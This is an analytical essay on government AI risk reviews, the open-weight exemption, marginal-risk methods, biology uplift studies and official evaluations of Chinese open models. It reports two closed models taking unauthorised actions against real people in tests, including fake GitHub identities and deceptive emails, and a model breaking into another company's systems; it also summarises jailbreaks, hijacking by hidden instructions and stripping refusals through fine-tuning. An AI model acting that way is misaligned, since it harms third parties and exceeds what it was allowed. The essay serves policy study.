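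The exemption also means that an open developer can't get an official finding that its model is safe. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a worry among smaller and open-source laboratories that customers will prefer closed models they regard as government-approved. Some companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model. A bank choosing between two suppliers might well prefer the one whose model the government has examined, even if the government never published the results. Closed developers could then gain from a review that outsiders can't judge.

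Ending the exemption might not solve this. If the government reviewed open models but kept the results secret, developers would face a gatekeeper and still have no public finding to show customers. They would need a published result, or at least permission to say what the reviewers had concluded.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign from the open-source side, led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before officials presented the framework. Nvidia attended the presentation, but smaller open-source companies generally did not. Political access helped the open-source side this time, or at least Nvidia, and could help developers of closed models in the future.

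MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting Meta skip a review of the newer model because it intends to publish the weights. This is a strong objection, since a review before release matters most when nobody can reverse the release. An advocate could accept the objection and still refuse to let these particular officials do the reviewing.

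The exemption has little effect on Chinese laboratories, which cause much of the concern about open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The framework relies on developers cooperating with Washington. Officials who want to restrict a Chinese model will have to use other powers, which the exemption doesn't limit.

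### Whether the exemption still stands

Officials said from the start that they were considering adding open models, telling companies so at the 4 August meeting, as Mitchell reported the next day. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability.

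No public announcement or news report shows that this had happened by 5 December 2026, so the exemption probably still stands. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and officials could have amended it since without disclosing the change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted in September that Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it, but that decision doesn't settle whether open models need a review.

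The term "frontier-level" is undefined. If it means matching the best closed model, open models may never qualify, because they have stayed a few months behind. If it means a fixed level of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 may already qualify, since it scores close to Mythos Preview, the model that prompted much of the alarm. An American company training a similarly strong open model can't tell which meaning officials would use.

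### The case for secrecy

Officials have sensible reasons to keep part of the process secret. Publishing a detailed hacking test could show attackers which methods work, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Companies also won't hand over unreleased models unless officials protect their trade secrets. Defenders of the White House's decision told Mitchell that the framework involved national security and was still changing.

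These reasons justify hiding test questions much better than they justify hiding the rules. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that evaluators should withhold anything that would help an attacker. But definitions and criteria are fairly safe to publish, and without them nobody can tell whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. People may suspect that a model passed or failed because its developer has friends or enemies in the White House. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, made a similar distinction between the benchmark and the rules of the programme.

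People who want stricter rules agreed with them about the secrecy. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy helps the largest laboratories, which know the rules, while everyone else has to guess. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a freedom of information request for the document.

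An open-source advocate should probably care more about published rules than about the exemption, because a developer could use the rules to test its own model in advance and challenge a decision that departed from them. The exemption could be lost if political support for it weakened.

### Moving CAISI closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry.

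No public evidence shows that anyone changed a CAISI result. But the June pause is good evidence that officials can suppress its findings, and one of the men who would oversee the three officials reportedly helped order that pause. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to investigate, because there may be no written instruction for Congress or a journalist to request.

The argument for the move is that an assessor far from the president gets ignored. CAISI tested Fable before the shutdown, but people closer to the president decided what happened. If CAISI's officials had worked in the White House, they might at least have been present for the decision. The Associated Press also reports an argument that a higher profile could bring CAISI more money. It receives $10 million a year, which is very little for the country where most of the leading closed laboratories are based.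 Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

CAISI needs to be independent as well as heard. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House in the summer, would raise its funding to $20 million, write its duties into law and require a study of moving it out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might not welcome bad news about a successful product. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but would offer less protection against an administration that dismisses the director or delays a report.

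### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI does, but it has far more money and publishes far more about the strongest closed models.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
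| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reports on Chinese open models in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on closed American models since June 2026 | None known | Yes |
| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |

The figure for UK AISI's budget is an estimate based on two comparisons with CAISI. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million budget and more than three times its staff.

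UK AISI is also close to political power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, who took the role in 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When ministers renamed the institute that February, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A later government could change its priorities again just as easily. An institute can be close to power and still publish, as UK AISI does, but its openness depends on ministers continuing to allow it.

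UK AISI has so far kept publishing its findings, including results on named American models. It released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* after two years of testing, and it published its July comparison of open and closed models while CAISI's pause was supposed to be in effect. Digital Today reported that in May 2026 UK AISI found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Mythos on its hardest set of hacking tasks, with an average success rate of 71.4% against 68.6%. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention.

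UK AISI still needs the goodwill of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could stop giving it early access to their models. It can download open models without their developers' cooperation. An open-source advocate might therefore suspect the institute of reporting more harshly on open models.

The best evidence against that suspicion is UK AISI's disclosure, in the summer of 2026, that two closed models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as two companies whose cooperation it needs.

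## Checking whether a test measures added danger

An assessor with no ties to either side could still measure the wrong thing. A test may show that a model gives accurate advice about a dangerous virus, but an open-source advocate will want to know whether publishing the weights makes an attack more likely. An attacker might get the same advice from a textbook, an older open model or a closed model with weak safeguards.

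That increase is the release's marginal risk, the p in the earlier example of a release decision:

marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without it)

The second term, the baseline, should include everything attackers could use anyway, such as the web, existing open models and closed models that people have learned to misuse. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is evidence about the first term only.

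### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to work out what an open release adds. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what they would do and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already send fraudulent emails, for example.
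3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Open models may help here, for instance by finding software flaws so that programmers can fix them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

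The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, when they knew of no attackers who had used open models to find them, and somebody would need to redo it for a model like GLM-5.3.

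The 25 authors include employees of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla AI, which had an interest in open release, so the paper deserves the same suspicion as one by former OpenAI staff. But its steps are hard to fault for bias, because someone who fears open models would need the same information to prove the danger. The authors also acknowledge that the method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

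### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose an assessor estimates a 0.50% chance of a catastrophic attack in the next year if a developer publishes a new model. Suppose also that a public body has decided to accept no more than 0.20 percentage points of added risk. These numbers are invented.

| What attackers have without the release | Chance of an attack | Added by the release | Verdict |
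|---|---|---|---|
| The web and textbooks | 0.10% | 0.40 points | Withhold |
| The same, plus existing open models | 0.35% | 0.15 points | Release |
| The same, plus closed models they can misuse | 0.42% | 0.08 points | Release |

The model and its test scores are the same in every row. The last row is the right one for a decision about this model alone, because people would still have the older models if this one were withheld. An assessor who used the first row would attribute risk to the new model that earlier models had created.

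But the last row is also the easiest to get wrong. Nobody knows how often attackers get useful help from closed models, which can refuse, and whose developers can ban them. If an assessor assumes that attackers always get that help, the baseline will be too high and the new open model will look safer than it is. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed service is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

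The added risk also depends on how soon others will publish an equally capable model. If a competitor will do so in three months anyway, withholding this model prevents only three months of added risk, which is about 0.02 points instead of 0.08 in the example.

### From a test score to an attack

Even with the right baseline, an assessor still has to estimate the chance of harm from a test score. A biological attack requires knowledge, a workable plan, practical laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and someone to carry it out, but most tests cover only the start of that list.

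| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions for the model | The model has the knowledge | Whether a person could use it |
| Planning exercise for people | The model improves a written plan | Whether anyone could do the laboratory work |
| Laboratory trial | The model improves practical skill | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, carrying out an attack |

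An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance of finding the right information from 90% to 100%, the overall chance goes up by only about a ninth, but raising the chance of getting the laboratory work right from 1% to 5% makes it five times as high. An excellent exam result may therefore indicate less added danger than a modest improvement at the hardest stage.

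Nobody can run an experiment on the last stage, so researchers look at history. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. This record is reassuring about the past, but we can't tell from it whether biological attacks are rare because they are difficult or because few terrorists want to try them. A helpful model would matter much more if difficulty is the reason.

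### How the dispute over baselines began

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, held an event at MIT where 17 people pretended to be bioterrorists and tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, one with its normal safeguards and one with extra training that removed them.

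The normal version usually refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours they had, although one person came very close. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for catastrophic misuse.

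The event was good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply, but it couldn't show added danger because no group worked with the web alone. Gopal and colleagues replied to this objection in the paper, saying that models can be dangerous without supplying secret information if they make complicated subjects quicker to understand. That may well be true, but the obvious way to measure how much quicker was to include a group without a model.

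In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) made a more general complaint about this missing comparison. 1a3orn checked the biology citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn argued that evidence of danger should show both that the model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking it is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the real obstacle is getting materials, a better explanation of the theory won't help an attacker much.

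According to 1a3orn, none of the cited evidence met both requirements. In the most-cited experiment, students questioned chatbots about pandemics, but again no group used only the web. Anthropic reported a growing risk after experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, but published its conclusions without the data. 1a3orn also pointed out that the reasoning of Gopal and colleagues would count against search engines, which also make information easier to find.

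The discussion below the essay improved the argument on both sides. One of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism. Other commenters objected that the policy paper was about future models, so the weakness of existing ones didn't refute it, and 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to that distinction. One supporter of open source said it was a losing argument to claim that AI is no use for bioweapons, because models are getting better at nearly everything.

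A harder problem, raised by a SecureBio employee, is that biosecurity researchers may have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. Another commenter replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be especially open about the rest of their reasoning, and should pay trusted critics to work with them. That seems right. An assessor could show the sensitive material to a vetted open-source sceptic, who could say publicly whether it supported the conclusion.

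### The first studies with a comparison group

Two studies published in January 2024 made the comparison that 1a3orn had found missing. In the first, Mouton and colleagues at RAND asked 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. Four teams used only the web, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person, and experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

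The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The 0.22-point difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64), and no team produced a plan good enough to use. But with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect, since its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024) quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack, which is a much stronger claim than 12 teams could support.

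The result is also hard to apply to open models. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to searching the web. The study therefore partly measured how well that chatbot's safeguards worked, and an attacker could have removed such safeguards from an open model by training it further.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports the second study, which had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the web, while the rest used only the web. Outside experts graded the written answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was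 statistically significant.

The biologists may have gained more because they knew how to use the advice. But they also had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so the study can't separate the two explanations. It tested only how well participants could find and write down information, in sessions of up to five hours and without letting GPT-4 browse the web. OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure, but it didn't treat the result as proof of safety and said that GPT-4 might give experts some help.

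### The laboratory trial and later evidence

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) went further in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by testing people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had the web without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials.

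Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

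Other results from the trial suggest that AI may have helped modestly. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

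An open-source advocate can fairly cite the trial against anyone who claimed that mid-2025 models turned beginners into virologists. The trial also suggests that people who study these risks don't always get the alarming answer they might expect. One of its senior authors works for METR, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which several closed developers support. The forum had a seat on the advisory board but no control over the design.

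The trial can't show that current open models are harmless. Its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. The best open models trail closed ones by months, so they have very probably overtaken all of these by now. Trials of this kind will always have that problem. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, which is about as long as open developers take to catch up.

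Some studies point the other way. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. The effect is large and fairly certain, but the tasks included no physical lab work.

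A reanalysis of the laboratory trial casts doubt on the idea that AI gives people knowledge but not practical skill, and that the need for skill will keep novices from succeeding. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use, and that a 2026 model got this right. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it even if novices' practical skills didn't improve.

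SecureBio has also argued that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills (Jia, Bostock and Mak, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*). Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise a person needs (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). Neither shows how much more often a novice would succeed with AI help.

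Companies pay for some of SecureBio's evaluations, so an advocate may want someone else to read the conversations. Still, the reanalysis makes the reassuring result look temporary. The best way to check would be to repeat the trial with a current open model and more participants, or with easier tasks that more people could finish.

### Testing the model that attackers will have

A repeat of the trial should use a modified version of the open model, because attackers can remove the refusals and then train the model further on the subject they care about. Testing the model exactly as its developer released it can badly understate the danger. OpenAI tried to allow for this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in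 the millions of dollars.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which worked almost completely and did little harm to its other abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. On one set of biology questions, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts. An assessor who tested only the release version would have reported that the model was very safe.

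The extra training made much less difference to hacking performance, because gpt-oss had not been refusing those tasks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the company's release decision. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. The altered model generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed under the High threshold, and on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

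The comparison was not quite fair, but its main flaws bias the result in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But they also used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model in biology. Real attackers would have to get past o3's safeguards, so this made the existing danger look greater and gpt-oss's contribution smaller. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better training data or tools might have made gpt-oss more capable.

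A worst-case test is relevant to novices because one skilled person can alter a model's weights and publish them for novices to download. Some open-source advocates may object that the test assumes an unrealistic attacker, since somebody with millions of dollars and expert knowledge of AI has other options and is hardly the novice that people worry about. But novices don't need that money or expertise to download the altered weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

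Worst-case testing is harder for an outside assessor than for a developer. OpenAI used its own training methods and computers, which few evaluators could match. An assessor with less money might only remove the model's refusals, which would reveal much of the risk in biology but could miss what a determined attacker would achieve. The assessor should at least report how much effort it made, because "we could not make the model dangerous" means little otherwise.

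### When small increases add up

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target". Each new open model raises the baseline that developers can cite when they release the next one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk even if no single release raised it much.

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 0.42% a year before the release, and the new model added 0.08 percentage points, well under the limit of 0.20. If five more models each add the same amount, all six pass. Together they raise the yearly chance to 0.90%, an increase of 0.48 percentage points, which is more than twice what the public body was willing to accept.

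This is a serious objection to using marginal risk as the only test. A developer deciding whether to release one model can reasonably ask how much risk that model adds, but a government choosing a rule should consider everything that would happen under it, including all the later releases it would allow. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little risk, even if the combined risk were unacceptable.

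The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline, where the assessor measures every release against the risk on a chosen date and adds up the increases. In the example, the first two models would pass with a total of 0.16 points, and the third would fail because it would raise the total to 0.24.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Its baseline is a world with no such open models and with good safeguards on closed models. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are. Even if the number is right, it applies to the whole group of models, so a developer can't use it to determine how many deaths one more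 release would cause after several others were already public.

The main weakness of a fixed baseline is that it can block a model that adds very little danger. Suppose a developer in another country ignores the rule and publishes models that use up the entire 0.20 points it allows. An American developer then wants to release a model that would add 0.01 points. Under the fixed baseline, the American developer would have to withhold it, which would prevent almost no harm and deny users all its benefits. If the assessor resets the baseline whenever this happens, small increases can start adding up again.

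Someone also has to choose the date of the baseline. A baseline from 2023 might rule out models that people have used for years without disaster, while using one from today would mean accepting all the risk that has built up so far. The total risk should also be able to go down. If companies that sell DNA get better at checking suspicious orders, the same models become less dangerous, and there should be room for more releases. Open-source advocates have reason to insist on this, because one fear raised in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay was that limits on open models would only get tighter.

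A fixed limit is most useful before anyone has published a model with a new and dangerous ability, because withholding the weights can still keep that ability from spreading widely, at least for a while. Once several comparable models are public, the marginal comparison better predicts the effect of another release. OpenAI's two questions for gpt-oss roughly combined these approaches, since one set a ceiling and the other compared the model with models already available. But OpenAI itself chose the ceiling, the comparison models and the meaning of "significantly".

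## Reading an official evaluation of an open model

Government assessors have mostly tested open models that a developer had already decided to publish. CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last written with UK AISI, and they show what this kind of testing can establish. Each report mainly compared the Chinese models with American ones.

| Models and date of report | Compared with | Tests | Main finding |
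|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, some private | Behind in ability, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models | 8 benchmarks and a censorship test | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks, two of them non-public | About eight months behind |
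| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Probably the best open model, about six months behind |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed American models | One hacking benchmark and a simulated network | Better than GLM-5.2, far behind the American leaders |

### What the first four reports found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first report. The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, matched DeepSeek's performance and cost 35% less on average. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American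 models.

CAISI ran two kinds of security test that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user tricks the model into doing something it would normally refuse. In a hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or other material the model reads for its user, and the model follows them. After a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models.

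Kimi K2 Thinking's results were more mixed. In CAISI's tests it scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but fell behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 60%), and on a non-public set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%).

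In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its security results were better than DeepSeek's, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused CAISI's hands-on tasks of writing an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to attack a program).

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

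To compare models over time, CAISI needs one number for each model, even if some models have taken different tests. It gets this number with a method inspired by item response theory, which researchers developed for scoring exams whose questions vary in difficulty. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is then

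p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in ability. CAISI's published scale works like chess ratings, where a gap of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400). A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task, and a model rated 200 points higher has about three times the odds.

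A model with ten times the odds of solving a task has less than ten times the success rate. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 1, so it succeeds 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time.

| Weaker model's chance | Chance for a model 200 points stronger | Chance for a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
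| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI put the lag at eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but this is only roughly true. The 199-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 implies that Opus's odds of solving any given task are about three times V4 Pro's. But V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. Because an overall score is a poor guide to a particular danger, CAISI's separate hacking score for GLM-5.2 is more useful for a release decision.

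The lag also depends on which tests go into the score. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning. The abstract puzzles were the only test of that subject in its summary, so they may have determined about a fifth of V4 Pro's result. By July, CAISI had dropped the puzzles. GLM-5.2's lag was six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, but the two models scored within about two points of each other on every other test they shared, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tests.

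### What the Kimi K3 results support

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot hadn't yet published its weights, and the way the company hosted the model limited them to a few hacking tests. The main one was ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for milestones such as making the program crash.

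Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on about half of the flaws. Kimi K3 failed to do so in all 41 tries, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% if the flaws are a fair sample of their kind.

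The assessors didn't name the American models, which are probably newer than Mythos Preview. That model scored 57.2% in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. The same report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, while the joint report gives it 24% and doesn't explain the change. A discrepancy of that size wouldn't eliminate Kimi K3's eight-point lead, but it could eliminate a lead of two or three points.

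The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that UK AISI had also used on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the steps are not equal units, so reaching step 17 does not mean Kimi K3 did 53% of the work.

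Earlier results make the gap look smaller. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises tests from April in which Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on the same network. If the two sets of tests were comparable, Kimi K3 was far behind the best models of July but slightly ahead of the best model of February.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The natural estimate of its success rate is 10%, but ten attempts can't pin the rate down. A standard 95% interval runs between two extremes. At the lower end, the true rate p is so low that even one success in ten would be a 2.5% fluke:

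1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.3%.

At the upper end, p is so high that getting no more than one success would be a 2.5% fluke:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 45%.

The result shows that Kimi K3 can complete this attack, but not whether it would succeed rarely or nearly half the time. It also supports the claim that Kimi K3 is less reliable than the best closed model, which succeeded seven times out of ten. If the two were equally reliable, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

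An attacker who can keep trying may not need a model that succeeds often. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 45%, four attempts are enough, while at 0.3% an attacker would need hundreds. UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000.

Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The assessors also gave Kimi K3 its initial access. The evidence supports their conclusion that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when somebody directs it to, but doesn't show that it could break into a bank.

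The comparison with American models is already out of date. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI reported no result for an open model on that network.

### Whether the critics of the DeepSeek reports are right

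In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the most detailed attack on the first report, Eric Hartford called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has an interest in the question because he makes Dolphin, a family of models without the usual refusals. But most of his complaints are specific enough to check.

Hartford objects that outsiders can't reproduce or verify results from CAISI's private benchmarks. The argument for keeping benchmarks private is that a model may have trained on public questions, which is known as contamination. GLM-5.2's results are consistent with contamination. It was only about 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, but 36 points behind on the private PortBench.

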